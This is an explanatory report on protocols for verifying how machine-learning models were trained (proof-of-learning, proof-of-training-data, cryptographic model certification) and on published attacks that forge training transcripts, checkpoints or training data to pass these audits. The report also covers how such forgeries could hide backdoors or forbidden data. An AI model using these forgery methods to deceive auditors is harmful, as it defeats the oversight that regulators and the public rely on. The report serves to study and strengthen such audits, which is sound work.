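A regulator that cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights can still ask how the developer produced them. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check the answer. The developer keeps a training transcript detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of the training run. The verifier repeats some parts and compares the results with the transcript.

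Jia and colleagues designed the protocol for two uses. If someone steals a model, its developer could show the transcript to a court, because the thief has only the final weights. A company that pays others to train a model could also use the transcript to check that they did the work. A lender's transcript would contain the same information for a regulator, although the protocol was not designed for that use.

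### What the prover logs and the verifier repeats

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient (how the model's error on the batch changes with each weight), and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. One pass through all the data is an epoch. In one of their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the 50,000 small training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in total.

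The prover saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. For every step it also logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The hashes prevent the prover from inventing suitable data later. The prover encrypts this transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This way, a thief can't copy the transcript or claim to have published it first.

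The verifier first checks the starting weights, which developers usually draw at random from a standard distribution. A statistical test shows whether the recorded weights fit that distribution. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. The test is sensitive enough that ResNet-20's weights failed it after about seven steps of training. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript.

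Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. In every epoch, it picks the Q largest moves, loads the checkpoint before each one and repeats the k training steps that followed, using the logged data and settings. A segment passes if the result is within a distance δ of the next recorded checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 steps (k = 100) and one check per epoch (Q = 1), the verifier repeats 20,000 of the 78,000 steps, or about a quarter.

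The verifier needs the threshold δ because rounding differs between machines. These differences build up during training because each step starts from the result of the last. Jia and colleagues measured the resulting error as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step on CIFAR-10, the error was about 0.1%. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, it was 96%, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Software settings meant to make training repeatable only reduced this to 57%, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore repeats short segments. It sets δ above the largest error in honest segments and below the distance between unrelated models.

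Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the steps that changed the model most in order to catch a simple forgery. A thief trains a new model for a short time, trains the stolen model a little further, and joins the two genuine transcripts. The only false step is the jump from the new model to the stolen one. A verifier that checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would find it about once in 390 attempts. In the experiments, the jump was much larger than any genuine step, so a verifier that checked the largest steps first would find it immediately.

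### A guarantee about cost

The protocol's security goal concerns the expected cost in computing and storage:

cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of spoofing.

This is weaker than soundness, because a forger could still succeed by spending as much as an honest developer. That is reasonable in a dispute over ownership, where a thief who has to pay for a full training run might as well train their own model. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because a lender that trained on forbidden records would pay for a second training run if its licence was worth more than the run.

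Jia and colleagues did not prove that the protocol meets even this goal. They studied forgers who work backwards from the stolen weights, looking at each stage for earlier weights that could have led to the later ones. Checking a candidate requires computing a gradient, which is also most of the computation in an ordinary training step, so they conjectured that this route can never take less computation than training. Several shortcuts they tried failed. They warned that a forger who knew Q could make Q large but genuine moves in every epoch so that the false ones went unchecked. Their suggested defences included checking some extra segments at random.

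### Checkpoints that no training produced

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which appeared later that year, showed how to forge transcripts that passed the protocol's tests with less computation than training required. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Zhang and colleagues altered training images in a similar way, so that each invented checkpoint appeared to follow from the one before.

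In their first attempt, they briefly trained a new model, then looked for a batch of altered images that would move it to the stolen weights in one jump. The errors were far too large. The successful attacks avoid large jumps.

The forger first draws random starting weights from the correct distribution and rearranges them so that they rank by size in the same order as the stolen weights. If the stolen weights are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 and the random draws are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, the forger arranges the draws as 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05. This brings the starting weights closer to the stolen ones, and they still pass the statistical test because it depends only on which values occur. The forger then divides the remaining distance into steps smaller than δ and records a checkpoint after each one.

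Finally, the forger alters the training images until the model fits them almost perfectly, so that training on them hardly changes the weights. In one test, this reduced the squared size of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12. Suppose the transcript moves the first weight from 0.3 to 0.9 in 100 equal steps of 0.006, and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.01. When the verifier repeats the first segment, the weight stays at about 0.300. The transcript gives 0.306, which is within the tolerance, so the verifier accepts it. The same happens at every later checkpoint.

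Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, one that alters the images batch by batch and a faster one that alters all the batches between two checkpoints together. The attack worked when the forged transcript had enough steps to keep its errors no larger than an honest transcript's, but few enough that it took less time to make than honest training. The last column gives the estimated time the faster version would need for the successful forgery with the fewest steps, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

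| Data and model | Steps, batch by batch | Steps, faster version | Lowest cost as a share of honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 | about 17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 | about 38% |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 | about 3% |

Zhang and colleagues say that a verifier could not stop the attack by demanding a minimum number of steps. Their results support this for the ImageNet pictures, where honest training took 20,200 steps, but not for the two CIFAR datasets, where it took 78,000. Every CIFAR forgery that took less work than training had at most 6,000 steps. A minimum of 10,000 would have blocked those forgeries, although it might also have rejected honest developers who used a faster training method.

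Members of the original group replied in 2022 with *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* Fang, Jia and colleagues accepted that the protocol had weaknesses but raised three objections to the attack. First, the forger needs the training data, which a developer can keep private by publishing only hashes. Second, the forger chooses how often to save checkpoints, which should be up to the verifier. When the group required a checkpoint every ten steps instead of every 100, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. Third, Zhang and colleagues reported errors for honest transcripts that were about a tenth of those in the original paper. The group suspected that Zhang and colleagues had trained and verified on the same machine.

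The second objection is the strongest. The first contradicts a concession in the original paper, where Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the training data and permission to change them. The attack also worked when the forger had only the half of CIFAR-10 that the real developer had not used. The third objection is that the machines might differ, but this would not obviously help the verifier. If honest errors are larger, δ has to be larger too, which lets a forger make larger errors.

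### Forgeries that cost almost nothing

Later in 2022, the protocol's seven designers and one new colleague published better attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The forger again draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones and records points along it. Because the prover supplies the learning rate, the forger can set it close to zero, so that training on any data leaves the weights almost unchanged. The forger therefore doesn't need to alter any images.

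The attacker only has to calculate those points, which for each checkpoint takes less work than running the model once over a batch. For a segment of 100 steps, honest training takes the equivalent of about 300 such runs. The batch-by-batch attack of Zhang and colleagues takes at least 43,100 if it adjusts each batch ten times, so it saves work only by producing a much shorter transcript. The new attack can produce a full-length transcript, and it passed on both CIFAR datasets even when the verifier repeated every segment.

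A second attack exploits the rule for choosing segments, as Jia and colleagues had feared. In each epoch, the verifier checks the Q segments with the largest moves. The forger trains honestly for Q segments with a high learning rate, which produces large moves, and invents the rest with smaller ones, so the verifier checks only the honest segments. If there is a checkpoint every ten steps and Q is five, the forger has to train for only 50 of the 390 steps in each epoch. The attack worked every time in tests with Q set to five. However, the forger has to know Q, and a verifier that checked more segments would start to find the false ones.

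Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the threshold δ to the size of the move, so that the error may not exceed the recorded move or the repeated one, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example, the recorded move is 0.006 and the repeated one is almost zero, so the permitted error is also almost zero and the segment fails. In their tests, this rule stopped their own attacks and those of Zhang and colleagues, but they do not claim that it would stop future attacks.

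### Why a security proof is out of reach

For a given training step, the ideal threshold is the smallest one that still accepts, say, 99% of honest repetitions. Fang and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists under mild conditions. Calculating it requires knowing how likely an honest error of each size is, which depends on the chip, the software and the stage of training, and nobody has a model that predicts it. Jia and colleagues used a single threshold, δ, because they assumed that the noise behaves the same way at every step. A single threshold has to be large enough for the noisiest honest step, so it is larger than necessary for the others.

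Even a perfect model of the noise might not be enough to find a workable threshold δ. If forgers' errors also follow a known pattern, the chosen limit on the false acceptance rate determines the largest δ that can be used. If honest provers need a larger δ than that, no value can both accept them and keep the false acceptance rate below the limit.

Checking only part of a transcript creates another gap in the proof. It is as good as checking everything only if the chosen segments include a false one whenever the transcript contains any. Nobody knows how to choose such segments without examining the whole run. The size of one weight change is little evidence of whether the changes around it are genuine.

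Even if the verifier could solve both problems and detect every false segment, a thief might still find a real training path that ends at the stolen weights. For simple models with a single best set of weights, every successful training run ends at those weights, so the thief can easily reach them. Neural networks have many good solutions, and theorists do not know whether knowing one lets a thief find a training path to it with less computation than training from scratch.

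The experiments suggest that a shortcut would be hard to find. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the random choices, and the finished models were further from each other than from a model with all its weights at zero. They then tried to steer a new model towards stolen weights by choosing the order of the training images, but in the cases they plotted, no single image moved the model closer. Inventing images did not work either, because the changes that brought the model closer to the stolen weights tended to make it worse at its task. All the successful forgeries are therefore records of training that never happened, and they pass because the checks are too loose, so stricter checks might catch them.

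Zhang and colleagues had suggested replacing the repeated segments with a cryptographic proof of the whole training run, but expected the overhead to be overwhelming. Three later designs are attempts to repair the protocol with less overhead.

### Removing the noise

If two honest machines always produced identical weights, the verifier could set δ to zero, leaving forgers no tolerance to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to produce identical weights on different chips.

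The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds the intermediate results, which usually removes small differences between machines. A difference survives only when a result lies close to the boundary between two rounded values. For example, if one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. In these cases, the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. Since this lets a dishonest trainer influence borderline values, the auditor should follow the log only where its own result is also near the boundary.

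Exact agreement makes it possible to settle disputes with hashes. Jia and colleagues had considered hashing the checkpoints in a tree, whose short top value commits the trainer to all of them, but rejected the idea because any rounding difference completely changes the hash. Without rounding differences, the trainer can publish the top value, and an auditor can repeat the training and build its own tree. If the top values differ, the two compare hashes halfway through the run. If those match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They then halve that part in the same way, and with 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the segment where the runs first diverge. A court or other referee then has to repeat only that segment to see who is right.

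The method is called optimistic because the client accepts the model unless an auditor objects. An invented checkpoint fails the audit even if the learning rate is zero, because the recorded weights change and the auditor's do not. A backdoor inserted halfway through training is also caught, provided that the client fixed the data and settings in advance. The drawback is that the auditor has to repeat the entire run, whereas Jia and colleagues wanted to repeat only a fraction of it. The method also needs at least one honest auditor who has the data, the computers and a reason to do the work.

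The experiments tested whether honest parties get matching results, but did not test the system against forgers. The method exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on three types of Nvidia graphics card. Both models are tiny by current standards.

### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for people who train models for a reward. It aims to make honest training the most profitable choice for a prover who cares only about money, rather than to catch every forger. In this report's terms, it is built for covert provers.

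The protocol specifies the task, including the learning rate, so a prover cannot set that rate to zero. It also supplies the random seed that determines the batches. The prover trains in stages, publishes a hash of the weights after each one, and only then learns which stages the verifier will repeat. The verifier picks these stages at random and requires its weights to match the prover's exactly.

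Suppose training costs $1,000 in 1,000 equal stages, the reward is $2,000, and a trusted verifier checks ten stages. An honest prover makes $1,000. A prover that skips a tenth of the stages saves $100 but passes only 35% of the time, so it loses about $200 on average. Skipping a single stage saves $1 but reduces the chance of passing to 99%, which lowers the expected reward by $20. In both cases the prover does worse than by training honestly, even if the only penalty is losing the reward.

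This calculation covers only provers who cheat to save computing time. Suppose someone offers the prover $100,000 to plant a backdoor that requires tampering with one stage. The prover has a 99% chance of getting away with it, and losing the reward would not deter them. Zhao and colleagues discuss extensions for attackers who do not mind losing money, but the main guarantee does not apply to these attackers, who may matter most to a regulator.

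The verifiers also need a reason to do their job. If nobody cheats, a paid verifier can save money by approving everything, and then provers can cheat safely. Zhao and colleagues solve this by having the prover train some stages with one of two alternative seeds and commit in advance to which ones. Verifiers earn money by identifying these stages, which they can do only by repeating the training. However, a dishonest prover can claim that a false stage used an alternative seed, and with honest verifiers this works half the time. In the example above, the prover that skips a tenth of the work would now pass 60% of checks and make about $300, which is still less than it would make by training honestly.

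In experiments with two small image classifiers, five of six kinds of attack always failed, because they falsified every stage and a single check exposed them. The sixth kind faked only some stages, and its success rate depended on how many stages the verifiers checked. Zhao and colleagues classify the earlier attacks by Zhang's and Fang's groups as changes to the training procedure, one of the five kinds that failed. They ran the experiments on a single computer, so the results do not show how well the protocol works across different hardware. A common seed gives every machine the same batches, but the machines can still round numbers differently. A footnote in the paper proposes using high precision and a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack, but this brings back the threshold. The rounding method of Srivastava and colleagues would suit this protocol better, though it would slow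 training.

### Asking what a transcript reveals about its data

The third repair no longer tries to repeat the prover's training on the original data. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the dispute between a developer and a thief. Both submit checkpoints and a program that performs the training steps, but no training data.

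The verifier picks a stretch of the transcript and searches for a small set of artificial images that, when fed to the prover's program, would take the model from the first checkpoint in that stretch to the last. It then trains three new models on those images and tests them on real pictures. In an honest transcript, the training data moved the weights, so the artificial images should capture some of what the data taught the model. If the thief made up checkpoints along a straight line between two sets of weights, there is little for the images to capture. The verifier awards the model to whichever party's artificial images produce the most accurate new models.

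Chang and colleagues tested seven forged transcripts based on four attacks. The first was the attack with a learning rate close to zero, and the second was a straight line with no data. In the third, the thief trained a new model on real data with an added pull towards the stolen weights. In the fourth, the thief started from the stolen model and trained it back towards random weights, using some wrong labels. The table shows the accuracy achieved with the honest transcript divided by that achieved with the best forgery, so a ratio below 1 means the forgery scored higher.

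| Data and model | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| CIFAR-100, small network | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The honest developer won every time when there were enough artificial images, and the margin tended to grow with larger models and harder data. With too few images, the verifier would have attributed the model to the thief in six of the settings. The narrowest win, 1.07, was against the thief who trained on real data while steering the model towards the stolen weights, the forgery most like honest training.

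All four attacks came from work on earlier schemes, so none was designed to beat this test. A thief who knew about the test could try to make the forged checkpoints carry more information about real images. The theoretical analysis rules this out only under certain assumptions, such as that finding data to produce a chosen change in the weights always takes more computation than an ordinary training step, which is part of what Fang and colleagues had left open.

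The method also requires an honest party to submit a competing transcript. It ranks transcripts against each other and sets no standard that a single one must meet, so a thief who submits the only transcript wins. A regulator auditing one lender has nothing to compare the lender's transcript with. And because the verifier never sees the training data, the method cannot show whether the lender left out some records or added forbidden ones. Proof-of-training-data, a related protocol, aims to show this by tying a transcript to a particular dataset.

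## Proving which data a model was trained on

Suppose a lender trains a model on medical records, which a rule forbids, and then gives the regulator a training transcript that lists only past loans. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose ways to expose such a lie. They call the problem proof-of-training-data, in which a developer has to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights.

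### Why this is harder than proving ownership

A proof-of-learning only has to make spoofing take at least as much computation as training, which is not enough to stop a lender willing to pay for another run to hide the medical records. The lender also has the real transcript and the computers it used for training. Choi and colleagues therefore want a protocol that withstands any spoof the prover can feasibly compute, even one that takes more computation than training did.

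Such a protocol must meet two requirements. Uniqueness means the lender cannot find a second dataset that would also produce its final weights if training honestly followed the protocol's rules. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. Uniqueness fails if the lender may choose the starting weights, because it could declare its finished model as the starting point and claim that it needed hardly any data.

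The verifier could check faithfulness by repeating the whole run in segments, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all its AI developers combined. Checks that use less computing power will almost certainly miss lies about a few records. Choi and colleagues therefore assume a covert prover, which lies only if it expects to get away with it. Their tests make detection likely, but they have no proof that every spoof fails. They also assume that the lender hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and that the verifier keeps them secret.

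### A starting point the lender cannot choose

The forgers of proof-of-learning transcripts picked convenient starting weights and made up batches of data to suit their checkpoints. Choi and colleagues remove both freedoms by deriving the run's random choices from the data. The lender hashes every record, joins the hashes to a number r of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

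Public programs then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the records. The developer leaves the last records in that order out of training, and the verifier uses them as a validation set for comparison. The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data.

If the lender changes one digit in one record, it gets a new seed, new starting weights and a new data order. This blocks made-up batches. To design a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the lender has to know the weights at that point in training, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the contents of the batch. The lender can try other values of r, of which there are about four billion, but a large dataset has so many possible orders that guessing will not produce a useful one. A batch that pushed every model in the same direction, whatever its weights, would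 get around this defence, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make one.

They are less certain that a lender cannot find a seed whose starting weights lead to the model it wants. Their informal argument is that swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so a trained network has an enormous number of equivalent versions. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of them. If these versions are far apart, a run is very unlikely to end near any particular one. The argument fails for simple linear models, where every run ends in about the same place, and for the rare networks whose equivalent versions coincide.

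### What a model remembers of its latest data

The seed determines the order the lender should have used, but the verifier still has to check that the lender used it. Choi and colleagues do this with an effect they had not seen described before. A language model briefly fits the text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has not seen.

They measure this with the loss L, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. For a record d and a checkpoint W, memorization is

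M(d, W) = (average of L over the validation set) − L(d, W).

If Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i, the memorization delta is the change during that segment:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose that before a segment the average validation loss is 3.30 and a record's loss is 3.28, so the record's memorization is 0.02. After the segment, the losses are 3.20 and 3.05, so its memorization is 0.15, a delta of 0.13. The model got better at predicting text in general, but it improved more on this record, which suggests that the record was in the segment.

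To test how reliable the effect is, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a different data order. They found the same effect in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints, it was hard to see in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest.

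A verifier can use the effect to test the data order. It finds the median delta for all the training data, then draws records from the segment the lender claims came just before a checkpoint. If the claimed order is false, about half of these records should exceed the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so only about 0.2% of the time. The verifier can pool results across all the checkpoints, so it needs few records from each.

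### Bounding the data left out

The deltas also give an upper limit on how much of a segment's declared data the lender skipped. The verifier first finds the value that a share p of the validation records fall below, for example the lowest 10%. Records that the lender skipped should behave like validation records, because the model saw neither, so a share p of them should fall below that value too. Records it did train on should rarely do so. If κ is the share of records skipped and a is the share of trained records below the value, the share of the whole segment below it is

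F = (1 − κ)a + κp.

The first term cannot be negative, so F is at least κp, and therefore κ ≤ F/p.

Suppose a segment has 1,000 declared records and the lender skipped 200. About 20 of those 200 fall into the lowest tenth. If 1% of the other 800 also do, that adds eight, so F is 2.8%. Dividing by 10% gives a limit of 28% on the skipped share, somewhat above the true 20%.

The limit can be high even when nothing is missing. If 5% of the trained records fell below the value in an honest run, the limit would be 50%. The verifier should therefore use the limit to decide which segments to retrain. In honest runs, the limit was close to zero for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models, but too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model.

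### Which spoofs the tests caught

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of spoof on GPT-2.

| Spoof | Simulation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | The transcript switched to a second run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments |
| Inventing checkpoints | Real training up to the fifth checkpoint, then a straight line to the final weights | No memory of the declared data at the invented checkpoints |
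| Leaving data out | The prover skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | A higher limit on the skipped share than in honest training |
| Adding undeclared data | One segment included 50% more web text or 5% computer code | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

The memorization tests did not detect the added data, because they compare records that the verifier knows about, and the lender does not declare the ones it wants to hide. To catch additions, the verifier has to retrain segments, and it first has to find the right ones. In the smallest Pythia model, retraining also exposed 3% of extra text in a single segment, but the change in the weights stood out only when that segment was in the middle of the run. When it was at the beginning or end, a verifier might not have known which segment to retrain.

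A lender could also skip as many declared records as it adds undeclared ones, so that the amount of training in each segment stays the same and the change in the weights looks normal. The limit on skipped data might then expose the swap. Choi and colleagues did not test such combinations, a gap that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out.

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For every 100 training records, the verifier calculates about four losses, each requiring roughly a third of the work of training on a record. Retraining adds another 5.6% for each of GPT-2's 18 segments that the verifier retrains. If a lender hides a modest amount of data in one segment without causing a visible jump, a verifier that retrains two segments at random has an 11% chance of picking the right one. Even then, the verifier can detect the extra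 data only if it moves the weights by more than the tolerance for rounding.

Choi and colleagues say their protocol misses small additions to the training data, so it cannot yet detect most copyright violations or the few poisoned examples that might plant a backdoor. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. A developer might hide larger changes by using a lower learning rate than it reports. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, a common stage in training current chatbots, because the developer does not know the data in advance and so cannot derive a seed from them.

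### Different data, same weights

Uniqueness matters most when someone asks a company to delete their data. EU law gives people a right to be forgotten, so a company that has trained a model on someone's records may have to remove the records' influence from the model, a process called machine unlearning. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without those records, but the company could spend much less by keeping the model and producing a transcript in which the records never appear.

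*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a company could forge a training transcript to hide its use of a deleted record. A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, two records that push a weight by 1 and 3 have the same effect as two that push it by 1.9 and 2.1. The company finds every batch that contained the deleted record, tries many random batches of other records, and substitutes the one whose update is closest to the original, leaving all the checkpoints unchanged. Unlike a thief, the company starts with a genuine transcript, so it has to forge only a few steps.

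Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither a model's weights nor its sequence of checkpoints can prove that a record was absent from training. The company has to show that it ran a suitable unlearning procedure, and the researchers suggest cryptographic proofs of the computation as one way to do so.

Choi and colleagues derive the seed for the starting weights and data order from the declared dataset, which prevents this kind of substitution after training. If the company drops the record from the declared dataset, the seed changes and no longer matches the original weights and data order. But a company that plans ahead can derive the seed from a clean dataset and add the forbidden record to a batch during training. The protocol does not catch such a small addition.

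### How exact a forgery can be

A verifier without such a seed can still catch substituted batches if the resulting updates differ from the original ones by more than rounding error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models on tables, images and text, repeated each recorded step ten times to find the rounding error, and then ran the published forging attacks against the same transcripts.

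| Records replaced | Number format | Forger's error compared with rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One record | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One record in 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same size to 10 times as large |

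Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed verifier can detect the existing attacks. Their evidence is strong for whole batches but weaker for single records in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format that developers often use for large models. Deletion requests usually concern single records. The forger's error was smallest when the model already predicted the record well, because such a record hardly affects the gradient, and larger early in training. If a model sees each record in many epochs, the forger must fake many steps, including early ones. Language models often see most of their text only once or twice, which leaves the forger fewer steps to fake.

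The verifier also has to set its error threshold correctly. When Suliman and colleagues repeated the training steps for one small image classifier on the same graphics card, rounding errors were about 10⁻⁸. On a different card, the errors reached 10⁻⁶ in one setting. A verifier that set its threshold using only errors measured on its own card would reject an honest developer who had used the other one.

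*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on real checkpoints, and every checkpoint sampled in the experiments met them. Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should accept no error. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that errors can vanish with that setup, but they consider it unrealistic to require it every time.

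They also asked whether better attacks could produce exact forgeries. For some networks, infinitely many batches give the same gradient if the inputs may be any numbers. But a forger needs batches that look like real data, with whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255 and proper labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such batches may be infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the case for tight thresholds. It proves that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of possible forgeries shrinks roughly in proportion as the verifier tightens its tolerance.

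### Later tests, including larger models

The largest model Choi and colleagues tested had one billion weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, studied models with up to 12 billion and found that they retain traces of the order of their training data long after training. The models assign slightly higher probabilities to text from later in training than to text from earlier. The correlation between a text's position in training and its probability is only 0.001 to 0.1, but it is clearly detectable across a million short passages. It also persists after other people train the models further. They tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned, and for all but six, a correlation as strong as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times.

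Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to show that one model derives from another, but it also exposed a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights had been trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The test strongly suggested that its developers had used the version with duplicates, with odds against coincidence of about 10⁶⁰ to one. The test required only the final model and the order of the training data in each version, with no checkpoints. Like the memorization tests, it can only confirm that a model was trained on the declared data, and would not reveal what else the model was trained on.

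*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical checks with retraining on very small models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The verifier trained its own reference model and compared its gradient statistics at each step with those the prover reported. Fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest runs to any statistical detector tested. Repeating randomly chosen segments of training caught them at about the rate that the spot-check formula predicts. The detectors' failure does not transfer directly to the memorization tests, because there the verifier calculates the losses itself from the checkpoints instead of relying on reported numbers.

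Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared the statistical test of Choi and colleagues with their own system and confirmed that the test could not reliably detect added data. Their system does the retraining during the original run. A recording program stores a hash of each batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after each step. Once these are stored, a random draw decides whether the developer's machine must repeat the step. The verifier later checks the signed record, so it needs neither the developer's hardware nor a full set of checkpoints. On a model with two billion weights, the system lengthened training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

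The system repeated 1% of the training steps and almost always detected added, removed or swapped data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. In these tests, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run. If a lender put all its undeclared records into ten steps, the system would have only about a 10% chance of repeating any of those steps. A verifier can also use the record to check whether a given text was in the declared data, but the hashes match only exact copies, so the check would miss a paraphrase.

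The fast version of the system also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers and holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter this program without invalidating the record. If that assumption is wrong, the developer could sign any training history.

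## Zero-knowledge certificates and forged training data

A verifier usually needs the lender's data and checkpoints to check a training transcript. A lender that wants to keep both secret can instead offer zero-knowledge proofs about its model, an approach Luck and colleagues call cryptographic model certification. They showed that a dishonest lender can often get a certificate for a bad model without making a false statement.

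### How a certificate works

The lender sends the regulator a commitment to its model, then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model misjudges at most, say, 5% of the applications in an audit set. The regulator sees neither the weights nor the training data. If the proof is valid, the regulator signs the commitment, which then serves as the certificate.

When a customer later applies for a loan, the lender sends its decision with a second kind of proof, which shows that the model behind the signed commitment produced that decision from that customer's details. The lender therefore cannot switch models after the audit.

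The regulator can also ask for a commitment to the training data and a proof that a prescribed training program turns that data into the committed model.

These proofs are sound, but each proof of accuracy covers only one audit set, and a model that passes on that set can still get most other applications wrong.

### A game the lender can win

Luck and colleagues describe this gap as a game. The regulator draws an audit set A at random from the population of applications and shows it to the lender. The lender then produces a model h and a training dataset. Three conditions decide the result:

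- f(h, A) = 1 if the model passes the audit on A.
- F(h) = 1 if the model would pass on a freshly drawn set with more than some chosen probability.
- L(h) = 1 if the model serves the lender's own purpose, such as refusing more than 90% of applicants.

The lender wins if f(h, A) = 1, F(h) = 0 and L(h) = 1. Under the game's assumption of perfect cryptography, the lender cannot win by exploiting a flaw in the proofs.

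A lender could try to pass an audit by writing a program that looks up the right answers for the audit set and refuses every other applicant. A regulator that demands a proof of training would catch this, because no training run produced the program. Luck and colleagues therefore forge the training data and leave the training code unchanged.

### Drawing boxes around the audit set

The main attack uses a decision tree, a model that sorts records using a series of tests, such as whether the applicant earns less than 40,000. The training program keeps adding tests until each leaf (the group of records at the end of a branch) contains only approvals or only refusals.

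The lender puts the audit applications into its training data with the correct decisions. It also adds invented near-copies of each one that differ in a single detail, all marked as refused. Suppose an audit application with an income of 40,000 and a requested loan of 10,000 deserves approval. The lender adds refused applications with incomes of 39,000 and 41,000 and the same loan, and two more with loans of 9,000 and 11,000 and the same income. The training program has to draw a boundary on every side of the approved application to separate it from the four refusals. The finished tree approves applications inside that small box and refuses those outside.

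Luck and colleagues proved that this works for any number of details. If an applicant outside the box shared a leaf with the audit application, at least one near-copy would lie between the two and share that leaf. That is impossible, because the leaf would contain both an approval and a refusal. The attack needs two near-copies per detail, so an audit set of 1,000 applications with ten details each needs 20,000 near-copies. The boxes must also be small enough that few real applicants fall inside one. This is harder if the form has only a few yes-or-no questions, because many applicants will match an audit application exactly.

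A proof of training does not expose the forgery, because the lender ran the prescribed program correctly. Defences against data poisoning do not help much either, because they are designed for a developer who wants to remove bad records that an outsider slipped into the data. Here the lender is both the developer and the attacker, so it can invent every record and ignore any instruction to clean the data.

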